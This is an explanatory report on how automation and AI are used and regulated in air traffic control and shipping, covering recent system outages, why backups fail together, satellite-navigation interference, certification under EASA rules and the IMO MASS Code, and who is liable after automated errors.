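Eurocontrol had added extra points to the route, as it normally does. The British program then looked for the point where the flight would leave British airspace. It rejected two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan, and came to DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original plan did contain DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The flight therefore appeared to leave British airspace long before entering it. The program disconnected itself to avoid sending bad data to controllers. Within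 about 20 seconds, the backup had taken over, read the same plan and disconnected itself too.

Staff could still type in flight data, but only for about 60 flights an hour, or roughly 8% of the 700 to 800 that the program handled in a typical busy hour.

The controllers had some time because, according to NATS, their system held flight data for the next four hours, though the data became less accurate as flights changed their routes and times. NATS limited British airspace to 360 flights an hour from 11:00, two and a half hours after the failure, then to 60 from 12:30 and 30 from 13:00. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, and the last limits ended at 18:03. The review found no reported safety incidents resulting directly from the failure, but the failure affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost £75 million to £100 million.

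The repair took so long partly because another system kept sending the same flight plan, which shut the program down again each time engineers reconnected it. The engineer who could do a full restart was on call at home and took an hour and a half to arrive. NATS did not contact the manufacturer for more than four hours, and the manufacturer estimates that it then found a solution within 30 minutes.

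The program had processed more than 15 million flight plans since 2018 without causing a delay. That record showed that it worked on ordinary plans, but a fault triggered only by a rare combination of route points could still go unnoticed. NATS had specified how the program should handle duplicate codes, but the manufacturer missed that logic when writing the software.

### The American network failure

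The nationwide ground stop of 13 November 2026 began with a router that L3Harris, the company that runs the FAA's telecommunications network, was installing at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford's preliminary account. A technician had failed to install the router on 21 October. On 13 November the technician tried again, unaware of a fault in the main fibre-optic line, and eventually forced the installation through. A flood of signals then spread from a backup copper line across the network.

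The network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. Radar and radio links became unreliable at 17 of the 22 en route centres. The FAA stopped departures from about 3:30 p.m. until 8:15 p.m. Eastern time, although officials usually describe the stop as lasting about four hours. Airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights over three days, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*.

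The companies and the government still disagree about who was at fault. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. The router maker Cisco says the two types can work together, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*. According to Cisco's analysis, L3Harris put routers with a certain broadcasting feature at the edge of the network when they belonged at its centre, then prolonged the outage by being slow to detect the problem. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that on 2 December Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked the department's inspector general to investigate both L3Harris and the FAA's oversight of it.

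Whoever was at fault, a single remote site should not have been able to disrupt most of the country. Bedford acknowledged a design flaw. According to KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*, Duffy told senators that the department had allowed the work on a busy Friday afternoon because it expected the site to have little or no effect on national traffic.

NewsChannel 5's *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* reports that government officials and SMART's maker denied any connection between the failure and the system, which had gone nationwide only three days earlier. All the explanations since then have concerned the routers.

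About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the stop began, and they landed safely. Some radar feeds and radio frequencies worked throughout. Chokshi's *Pilots and controllers kept communicating during ground stop of US flights* lists other ways to reach a crew, including emergency frequencies, text messages, satellite links and coloured lights from a control tower. The outage also came and went unpredictably. Michael McCormick, a former FAA airspace manager, called it a "rolling outage" in an interview for *Why a problem on the ground can affect flights thousands of miles* (Bohrer and D'Innocenzio, 2026). Such an outage makes it harder to move traffic to a neighbouring centre, because that centre may be the next to lose its radar.

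This failure also shows a weakness in the idea that people can take over from machines. Controllers need radar and radio just as ground software does, so replacing one with the other would not have helped. Onboard collision avoidance equipment does not depend on the ground network, which is a good reason to keep it separate no matter how much of the controller's job software takes over.

### Why the backups failed too

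Backups failed or helped cause the problem in two other American outages. In January 2023 the FAA lost the system that sends pilots notices about hazards such as closed runways. The FAA (2023) found that contract staff had accidentally deleted files while trying to synchronise the main database with its backup. The agency stopped departures from about 7:15 to 9:07 a.m., according to its testimony to the Senate. Airlines cancelled more than 1,300 flights and delayed over 11,000 (Schaper, 2023, *Grounded flights were the result of employees deleting critical files, FAA says*).

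In September 2025, two cut cables disabled the main and secondary data routes to the approach control centre in Dallas, according to CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*. The FAA said L3Harris had failed to make sure the backup arrangements worked.

Britain fared better in July 2025, when NATS responded to a radar fault by switching to a backup and reducing traffic (Topham, 2025, *Air traffic control failure an isolated incident, says UK minister after meeting*). The fault lasted 20 minutes, but airlines still cancelled more than 150 flights (International Airport Review, *Second major air traffic control technical outage in two years*).

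| Failure | Duration | What happened to the backup | What kept people safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pilot notices, January 2023 | Nearly 2 hours (ground stop) | Staff deleted files while synchronising it | Stopping departures |
| British flight plans, August 2023 | 6 hours | It ran the same software and failed on the same plan | Stored data, manual entry and traffic limits |
| British radar, July 2025 | 20 minutes | It worked | The backup and reduced traffic |
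| Dallas approach control, September 2025 | About 5 hours (ground stop) | A second cut cable disabled it | Stopping departures |
| US network, November 2026 | More than 4 hours (ground stop) | The flood of data spread through a backup line | Remaining radio and radar, and stopping departures |

A common-cause failure, in which one cause disables both a system and its backup, can make the backup worth much less than it seems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main system and its backup are each out for one hour in 10,000. If they fail independently, both will be out together for only one hour in 100 million. But if just 1% of the main system's outages have a cause that also disables the backup, both will be out for about one hour in a million, which is 100 times as often. A third copy of the same software would barely change that figure.

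Separate power supplies, data feeds and equipment rooms protected the two British programs against a fire or a broken computer, but not against a flight plan that neither could process.

### False positions and cyberattacks

Interference with satellite navigation can affect every aircraft or ship in a region at once. Satellite signals are weak when they reach a receiver, so a transmitter on the ground can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them to produce a false position (spoofing). The International Air Transport Association reported that airliners lost their satellite signal 220% more often in 2024 than in 2021.

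A false position also misleads others, because AIS on ships and ADS-B on aircraft broadcast whatever position the onboard receiver reports. In June 2025, during the fighting between Israel and Iran, the maritime data company Windward counted nearly 1,000 ships a day in and around the Persian Gulf with disrupted positions.

On 17 June the tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn collided near the Strait of Hormuz and caught fire. The interference with satellite navigation in the area may have contributed, but the United Arab Emirates, in its first account, blamed a navigational misjudgement aboard one of the ships. A month earlier, the container ship MSC Antonia had run aground near Jeddah after its AIS track began jumping about, and analysts suspected interference. Neither case shows that bad satellite positions alone will cause an accident, because officers can still navigate by radar and by sight.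 A ship that steered itself mainly by satellite would lack those checks.

Somebody can also broadcast an AIS track for a ship that isn't there. A VTS centre can compare the track with its radar, but software cannot safely delete every AIS track without a matching echo, because a headland may be hiding a real ship from the radar. Keeping every false track would be safer than deleting a real one, but would fill the display with warnings.

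Ground radar and TCAS can still help keep airliners apart when satellite positioning fails, because they don't need it. Some automation plans depend more heavily on satellites. The Mallard program, for example, relies on aircraft holding fixed lanes. If interference with satellite signals stopped them from doing so, many pairs of aircraft that had needed no attention would suddenly need it. The United States keeps a reduced network of ground radio beacons for navigation without satellites, but routes between beacons are less flexible.

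Cyberattacks make it even harder to keep a backup independent of the main system, because an attacker can choose a busy hour and try to disable both together. Officials found no evidence of an attack in the American outages of 2023 and 2026. But in September 2025, ransomware in one supplier's check-in software disrupted Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin airports at once. The attack didn't affect air traffic control, but a shared supplier of traffic software could create the same kind of risk. Keeping planning tools such as SMART separate from controllers' systems limits how far an intruder or a fault can spread. Full automation would make that separation harder to maintain, because planning software would have to send its decisions to the software that controls the aircraft.

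### What each remedy costs

The table roughly compares remedies for the 40-aircraft sector. It assumes that entries stop at once and each remedy works immediately. It uses the rule that splitting a sector in half raises its capacity by about 41%, and an invented figure of 30 aircraft for a controller helped by a simple backup program.

| Remedy | Aircraft allowed in normal use | Time over the limit after a failure |
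|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 9.4 minutes |
| Standby controller, so that the sector can split | 40 | 7.1 minutes |
| Simple independent backup program | 40 | 3.8 minutes |
| Lower traffic limit | 22 | 4.8 minutes |
| Traffic limit a person can handle alone | 15 | None |

Lowering the limit on aircraft is the surest protection, but it reduces capacity the most. Limiting the sector to 22 aircraft gives up 45% of what the software could handle in every busy hour, and a limit of 15 removes the reason for automating.

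Reserve staff are expensive too, and may not be fast enough. NATS calculated that it would need about 200 more staff, costing £10.75 million a year, to process flight plans by hand at 80% of its program's capacity. They would pay for themselves if a failure like the one in 2023 happened every seven to nine years and they prevented its whole cost. But they would prevent only part of it, and NATS also expected more typing errors. The review panel agreed that full manual cover was not justified, though it wanted NATS to look at smaller improvements.

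An independent backup reduces capacity only slightly but is expensive to develop and test. NATS uses different software in the backups for its most critical systems, including radio and radar, but not in the backup for its flight plan system. Neither NATS nor the manufacturer knew of any other air traffic service that used different backup software for flight plans. The panel asked NATS to review this policy. By the end of April 2025, 18 of the panel's 34 recommendations to NATS and others were complete, according to the Civil Aviation Authority (2025).

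Software can also be designed to lose its functions gradually. A controller who loses automatic solutions but still has conflict detection can handle more aircraft than one who loses both. The British program could in theory have set aside the flight plan that caused the failure and continued with the rest. NATS replied that the program could not determine whether one plan was faulty or many, and that a missing plan could leave controllers without accurate information about an aircraft. This is a serious objection to discarding plans silently, but a weaker one to setting off an alarm that identifies the plan so that staff can deal with it. NATS said the error had also prevented the program from identifying the plan, so the program would have needed a different design. The manufacturer agreed in hindsight that the backup should never have received a plan that had just shut down the main program.

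A rehearsed shutdown takes away almost no capacity until somebody uses it. Even the 18,000 cancellations in November 2026 were well under 1% of a year's American flights. Stopping departures when a system fails therefore loses much less capacity than running every sector below its limit all the time, as long as controllers can handle the aircraft already in the air. Clearances that stay safe for 15 minutes would help them do that, as would regular simulator practice in which the software fails while the sector is full.

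Staff also have to notice the failure quickly. After a similar router upgrade disrupted American flights in November 2009, the FAA found that the system meant to warn engineers of overloaded routers had also failed. Duffy made a similar complaint about monitoring in 2026. The risk from upgrades will continue, since L3Harris still has to do most of the more than 3,600 planned router conversions.

Ports would need a different kind of reserve for crewless ships, in the form of empty anchorage space. If a fault stopped ten of them at once, the port would need room to anchor them clear of the channel, so it would have to keep that space free even on ordinary days.

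## How are these systems approved, and who answers for them?

Regulators approve traffic systems mainly by examining how engineers designed and tested them, because accidents are too rare for a trial period to show whether a system is safe. Europe is still writing its rules for AI in air traffic control. An international code for autonomous cargo ships took effect in July 2026, but it is voluntary and sets no maximum accident rate for crewless ships. After an accident, victims would probably claim first against the airline or shipowner, which would then try to recover the money from the companies that supplied the software.

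### Why a clean record proves so little

Suppose a regulator will accept software that separates aircraft only if it causes fewer than five fatal collisions in a billion flight hours. Call this rate p. If the true rate were p, the chance of flying n hours without a collision would be about e^(−pn). A clean record rules out p with 95% confidence once that chance has fallen to 5%:

e^(−pn) = 0.05

n = ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p

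Here 3/p is 600 million hours. If each of Europe's 11.1 million flights in 2025 lasted two hours, it would take 27 years of European traffic to accumulate that many. A single collision in that time would raise the requirement to about 950 million hours, or 43 years. Software that only just met the target would have a 5% chance of completing the first 600 million hours without a collision.

The British flight plan program had processed 15 million plans in about five years before it failed in 2023. By the same formula, that record could rule out only failure rates above one in 5 million plans, or roughly one failure every 20 months.

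The formula also assumes that the software and the traffic stay the same. Every update changes the software, so a developer who corrects a fault can't simply keep counting from the old total.

### What regulators examine instead

Engineers can divide an accident into steps that happen often enough to measure. In a hazard analysis, they list what could go wrong and what else would have to fail before anyone was hurt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that:

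- the software issues an unsafe clearance once in 10,000 flight hours
- a separate checking program misses one unsafe clearance in 1,000
- one in 20 of the missed clearances leads to a collision

Multiplying these figures gives five collisions in a billion hours. To support the assumed rate of unsafe clearances with 95% confidence, the team needs 30,000 simulated flight hours without an unsafe clearance. To support the assumed miss rate of the checking program, the program has to catch 3,000 unsafe clearances in a row. Both tests are feasible, but testing the collision rate directly would take 600 million hours of trial flying, which is not feasible.

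The multiplication is valid only if the two programs fail independently. If 1% of unsafe clearances came from bad radar data that also misled the checking program, the result would rise to about 55 collisions per billion hours. The IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* asks designers to consider both single failures and events that could affect several systems at once, and to rely mainly on independent layers of protection.

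Design assurance is meant to catch mistakes that testing may miss. Engineers write down what the software must do, link each requirement to the code that carries it out and to a test of that code, and have someone else check the links. These checks might have revealed that the British flight plan program was missing logic.

Simulation can produce thousands of rare situations, but the results are reliable only if the model is accurate. Early simulations of TCAS, for example, underestimated how far pilots would climb or descend. Regulators can also restrict a system to certain conditions, such as quiet night traffic, and require its operator to report failures and near misses. The 3/p rule still applies, but starting small limits the harm if the analysis was wrong.

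### Why learned software is harder to approve

Engineers can't trace a requirement to the code that meets it in a neural network. The network that learned to keep two aircraft apart is a large set of numbers, which training adjusted until the penalties fell. It contains no instruction to keep the aircraft 5 miles apart.

Neural networks are also harder to test. If a programmer defines a head-on encounter as one within 15 degrees of opposite courses, a tester knows to try 14 and 16 degrees. With a network, nobody knows where such changes in behaviour occur. Retraining it to correct one error may also change how it responds to situations it used to handle well, so the team has to repeat all its tests.

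Examiners face a similar problem if they grade software like a trainee controller, as Project Bluebird did. They can assume that a person who resolves a crossing conflict at 35,000 feet could also resolve one at 33,000, but they would have to test a neural network at both altitudes.

ACAS X avoids some of these problems because regulators can examine its fixed table of advisories and trace each entry to penalties and probabilities that engineers chose.

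Another approach is to add a conventional safety check that can reject the learned software's manoeuvres. Such a check worked well in the simulated Singapore anchorages until the position data became unreliable, so approval would depend largely on the check and its sensors. This is a sensible way to begin, though a cautious check will also reject some unusual but safe manoeuvres and lose part of the benefit of using learned software.

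### Europe's unfinished rules for air traffic

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI into three levels. The examples in the table are illustrations, not EASA's own classifications.

| EASA level | Relationship to people | Possible use in air traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assists a person | Recommending a reroute |
| 2 | Cooperates and collaborates with a person | Sharing tasks with a controller |
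| 3 | Advanced automation, with the person remote or absent | Separating simple night traffic alone |

EASA's level numbers don't match the control levels in the European ATM Master Plan. At the plan's level 3, a controller supervises and can still object, while EASA's level 3 includes operations with no human user present.

Binding rules are further along for the lower levels. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025, which contains general standards for AI that assists people or works with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not issued its responses in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the standards to individual parts of aviation. EASA lists the rules on air traffic services, ground equipment, controller licensing and U-space among those affected.

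So far, only a concept paper covers Level 3. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August on a new version, which also covers reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (software that reasons with explicit rules). A rule-based controller like Hawk might therefore count as AI even though it doesn't learn from data.

The EU's AI Act applies to aviation mostly indirectly. Its requirements for high-risk systems include risk management, record keeping and human oversight. The Act imposes these requirements directly on products such as toys and medical devices, but relies on aviation law to apply them to civil aviation, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains. Under Article 108 of the Act, EU officials must take the high-risk requirements into account when they write detailed rules for AI safety components in several parts of aviation, including air traffic management. An amending regulation,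 which the European Parliament (2026) backed in June, adds this duty to seven more articles of the main aviation regulation and leaves existing aviation authorities in charge of approvals (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*).

The Act's deadline for safety components in products, 2 August 2028, therefore matters less for air traffic software than when EASA finishes its rules. EASA presents its November proposal as the response to the Act's high-risk requirements. A duty to take human oversight into account also leaves more freedom than a fixed rule would, which could matter for level 3 systems that run with nobody present.

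The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component. A function that only assists users or improves performance is not automatically high-risk if its failure creates no danger. Software that resolves conflicts would clearly remain a safety component. A planning tool like SMART is harder to classify, because its failure would usually cause delay but might contribute to overloading a sector.

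### The American arrangement

In Britain, NATS controls air traffic and the Civil Aviation Authority regulates it. In the United States the FAA does both, so it was the buyer and user of SMART and also judged whether it was ready. The GAO audit that House Democrats have requested would provide an outside assessment.

Drone companies may face a more formal approval process than the FAA did when it introduced SMART for airliners. If the final Part 108 rule keeps the proposed certificates, a private provider planning parcel flights will have to satisfy an outside regulator, which the FAA did not have to do. SMART leaves separation to controllers, so the difference may be tolerable now, but it would be much harder to defend for software that issued clearances.

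### How the MASS Code approves a ship

IMO's MASS Code took effect on 1 July 2026 for cargo ships under the main ship safety treaty, SOLAS. It excludes warships and high-speed craft, and IMO has postponed a decision on passenger ships until it has more experience (Morgan, 2026, *IMO Adopts MASS Code*). The relevant part of SOLAS generally covers international voyages, so ships on domestic routes, such as Japan's autonomous ferry, still need national approval.

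The Code applies to a ship only if the technology supports or replaces the crew in a function they would otherwise perform, and if the country where the ship is registered (the flag state) considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. It can apply to a single function, such as navigation, even with a full crew on board.

Suppose a company wants to sail a crewless container ship from Norway to Rotterdam, supervised from a remote operations centre in Scotland. The company first writes a concept of operations, which describes the ship, how tasks are divided between people and software, and how control passes between them. It also defines an operational envelope, the conditions in which the ship can operate safely. These might include waves no higher than 4 metres, visibility of at least 2 miles and a working data link.

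The flag state reviews the preliminary design and the risk assessment. The company then tests the parts, the whole system and finally the ship at sea, under a provisional certificate for a set area and period. Final approval follows if the results support the design. Inspectors return every year and after major changes, including software updates that may affect security or stability. In IACS's *Comments of substance on document MSC 111/5/6* (2026), the classification societies, which inspect ships for many flag states, asked for the ship's record to name the certified software version and show when an update requires a new check.

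If a camera fails, the ship can keep operating in what the Code calls a degraded state, provided its other sensors can do the job. If fog cuts visibility below 2 miles, the ship is outside its envelope and must enter a fallback state that the company has planned, such as slowing down or anchoring clear of the channel. If that fails, the company activates a contingency plan, perhaps by sending a tug.

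Approval that limits where an autonomous ship may operate is a large change for shipowners. Waters (2026), in *The Voluntary MASS Code*, points out that conventional ships usually face no such limits apart from draught and ice. An owner who hires out an autonomous ship may need a contractual right to refuse voyages beyond the ship's approved limits.

### Goals instead of numbers

The first two parts of the Code are prescriptive, but the third, which covers navigation and other ship functions, sets goals. For collision avoidance, the navigation system must provide a means of complying with the COLREGs. Its decisions should be timely, and its manoeuvres should not create another intolerable risk. The Code gives no minimum passing distance or detection range.

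Morgan defends this approach by arguing that the technology is changing faster than IMO can revise its rules, so a detailed rulebook could be out of date before it became mandatory. That is a good reason not to prescribe a type of camera, but a weaker one for not specifying how reliably the ship must detect a small boat, since that requirement would apply to any sensor. Without common figures, two flag states could reach different decisions on the same evidence.

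The overall standard is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. Waters notes that what counts as equivalent safety is one of the questions left for the trial period. A company therefore has to agree its evaluation criteria with the flag state case by case.

### A master on shore

Every autonomous ship must have one human master at any time, in any mode of operation. The master may be in a remote operations centre, and several masters may take turns during a voyage. Each needs enough time to understand the situation before taking command. The centre and the ship must both show clearly where the ship is being controlled from, and it must never be possible to control it from two places at once.

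If anyone is on board, however, the master should be there too. The ore carrier planned with an empty bridge and engineers below would keep its master on board. Read literally, this rule conflicts with the Code's chapter on search and rescue, under which an autonomous ship should be able to shelter survivors and let them talk to the remote centre. A crewless ship that picked up people from a life raft would then have people on board but no master.

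The remote centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates. The centre must be secure against intruders, and its failure must not leave a ship in a dangerous state. If attackers take over the centre, the ship has to isolate itself and enter a fallback state or pass to another control station. Remote operators need qualifications at least equal to those required at sea, plus training for work ashore.

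The Code doesn't limit how many ships one operator or master may look after. It leaves this to staffing documents and a watchkeeping plan that flag states approve. It also says that adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may require a review of the original assumptions. That makes some sense, but the company has to supply figures on operators taking over from the automation, and trials so far have rarely published them.

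IMO also chose not to include separate rules on how a master may delegate duties, according to its *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*. A master ashore still has to sleep, and will then depend on a watchkeeper who may be supervising several ships.

### Does human oversight contradict autonomy?

The Code describes autonomous equipment as working without human intervention, yet requires people to oversee and control it. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, considers this a contradiction and doubts that any function could be completely autonomous in practice under such rules, citing the minimum manning requirement as further support. Friedman is also unsure whether a remote centre could run automatically. If it could, people would no longer be central to the operation, and if it couldn't, the ship might not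 count as autonomous.

Friedman was working from an advanced draft, and the adopted text resolves part of the objection. It defines equipment as autonomous if it is designed and verified to determine control actions without human intervention under specified conditions. Equipment can meet that definition even if someone is ready to override it, just as an autopilot steers by itself although an officer can switch it off. The manning document may assign posts to people ashore, so it need not require anyone aboard. The Code also defines a remote operator as a qualified person and requires centres to have enough of them, which would make it hard for a fully automatic centre to comply.

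Under the Code, people responsible for the ship should "always be able and prepared" to take over from the software without risk to the outcome, but experiments on supervision give little reason to think anyone can stay prepared through hours in which nothing happens. If flag states apply this requirement strictly, each ship may need someone's close attention and owners will save little labour, but if they apply it loosely, the person in charge may be unable to take over safely. The Code also calls for "ample time" to take control, but doesn't specify how many minutes that is. Setting a tested takeover time for each ship and type of water would do more to resolve the problem than redefining "autonomous".

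Friedman also sees conflicts with the law of the sea. Foreign ships may pass through a country's territorial waters if their passage is innocent, but a ship can lose that right by collecting information in a way that harms the country's security. A ship that navigates by cameras and sends their images to a centre abroad might raise suspicion even if nobody intended to spy. This concern seems realistic because a coastal state can't easily tell from outside what a ship is recording.

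Friedman is less convincing on pollution. The law of the sea defines pollution as something people cause, so Friedman argues that a spill caused by software might fall outside the definition. But people own the ship, put it into service and command it, and states have a separate duty to prevent pollution from vessels. Friedman accepts that keeping people in charge might help solve the problem.

### What IMO has still to decide

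IMO plans to learn from the voluntary Code through an "experience-building phase". In May, the committee ran out of time to design this phase and put it on the agenda for its next session, which runs from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). At the start of December, the committee still had to agree on a framework, a reporting form and a shared store of data, and to decide what its specialist sub-committees should review.

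The reporting form may be the most important of these. Suppose, for illustration, that conventional cargo ships have one serious navigational accident every 100,000 hours. By the 3/p rule, autonomous ships would need 300,000 hours without such an accident to show that they were safer. Fifty ships, each sailing 6,000 hours a year, would reach that total in a year. Observation could therefore show much more at sea than in aviation, provided that states pool their data and count accidents the same way. Even a fleet exactly as safe as conventional ships would have only a 5% chance of completing that year without such an accident, so one or two accidents would not show that the technology was less safe.

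The form should also record takeovers and near misses, along with hours sailed and the type of water. Some governments at the May session wanted standard reporting, while others worried about the burden, particularly on developing countries with few specialists.

IMO expects to adopt a mandatory code by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called these dates unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The committee kept its 2030 target but accepted that it might have to revisit the date. Binding training standards for remote operators will also come later, after guidance written during the trial period. One delegation said there was too little experience to decide whether a remote centre could legally count as part of a ship's bridge, though the Code already adopted lets flag states treat it that way.

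### Who pays after a collision at sea?

Suppose the crewless ship from Norway hits a fishing boat off the Dutch coast. Its cameras detected the boat, but the software classified it as a buoy. The operator in Scotland received an alert two minutes before the collision, while helping another ship.

The fishing boat's owner would probably claim against the shipowner. The Code has no rules on compensation, but because it keeps a human master responsible, Waters expects the master, and in turn the shipowner, to remain primarily liable. Where the law requires proof of fault, the fishing boat's owner could cite the operator's slow response or the decision to give one person several ships. The claim would be harder if everyone had used an approved system correctly and the software had made a classification error. A court would then have to decide whose fault the error was, and Waters finds little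 case law anywhere to guide it.

The shipowner might next claim against the company that runs the remote centre. The company employed the operator and perhaps decided how many ships each operator supervised. But such companies do not yet have to carry liability insurance, so it might be unable to pay for a serious accident.

A claim against the software developer would depend heavily on the contract. If the developer had promised that the system would recognise fishing boats in daylight, the owner would have a good case. If the developer had promised only that the system would pass the certification tests, and the system had passed them, the owner might recover nothing. Waters advises buyers and developers to agree in advance who bears such losses.

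This example also involves three states. Norway certified the ship, Britain hosts the centre, and the accident happened in Dutch waters. Waters expects states to work out the relationship between flag state and host state case by case at first. Suing Norway for approving the ship would probably be difficult, since courts in many countries are reluctant to hold regulators liable for such judgements.

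If fog had reduced visibility below the ship's approved limit, the insurer might dispute the cover and the fishing boat's owner might argue that the ship was unseaworthy. The Code doesn't settle either question.

Good records would at least help establish what happened. Ships must keep data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct the software's decisions and any remote operations. Investigators can demand the data, but the Code does not give the fishing boat's owner the same right.

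### Who pays after a wrong clearance?

Suppose software in a European control centre issues clearances unless the controller objects. The software underestimates an airliner's weight and proposes a climb through the level of another aircraft. The controller has 30 seconds to object and sees nothing wrong, so the clearance is issued. The airliner climbs too slowly, the collision avoidance system (TCAS) orders the other crew to descend, and several passengers not wearing seat belts are badly hurt.

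The injured passengers would normally claim against their airline. Under international treaties, an airline may have to compensate passengers even if its crew did nothing wrong. Here the crew was right to follow TCAS, so the airline would have a strong reason to try to recover the money from the air traffic company.

The company might reply that the controller could not have known the aircraft's true weight. That would defend the controller better than the company, which had relied on a supervisor who could not detect this kind of error. The company's case would be stronger if it had tested how often controllers caught wrong clearances and limited the software based on the results.

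The company could then make a claim against the manufacturer. With conventional software, the company might be able to show that the program broke a written requirement, as the British flight plan program did. With learned software, the requirement may be only an error rate. If the contract allowed one unsafe clearance in 10,000 flight hours, a single unsafe clearance would not prove a breach. The company would need records from many thousands of flight hours to show that the software was worse than promised.

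The state may both regulate the air traffic company and own it. In the United States, the FAA runs air traffic control, so a claim over a wrong clearance would be against the federal government.

Aviation differs from shipping mainly in who chooses the automation. A shipowner buys its own navigation software and can decide not to use it, but an airline doesn't choose the control centre's software, and its pilots normally have to follow the clearances. As ground software makes more decisions, more of the cost of accidents should therefore fall on air traffic companies, while in shipping much of it is likely to stay with the owner.

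Staff could also face prosecution. After the Überlingen collision, a Swiss court convicted managers over staffing, and prosecutors in a future case might likewise ask who decided that a single supervisor with 30 seconds to object was an adequate safeguard. Money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?* reports that aviation professionals surveyed by EASA in 2024 and 2025 accepted AI for analysis and assistance but wanted clear rules on responsibility when automated systems make important decisions.
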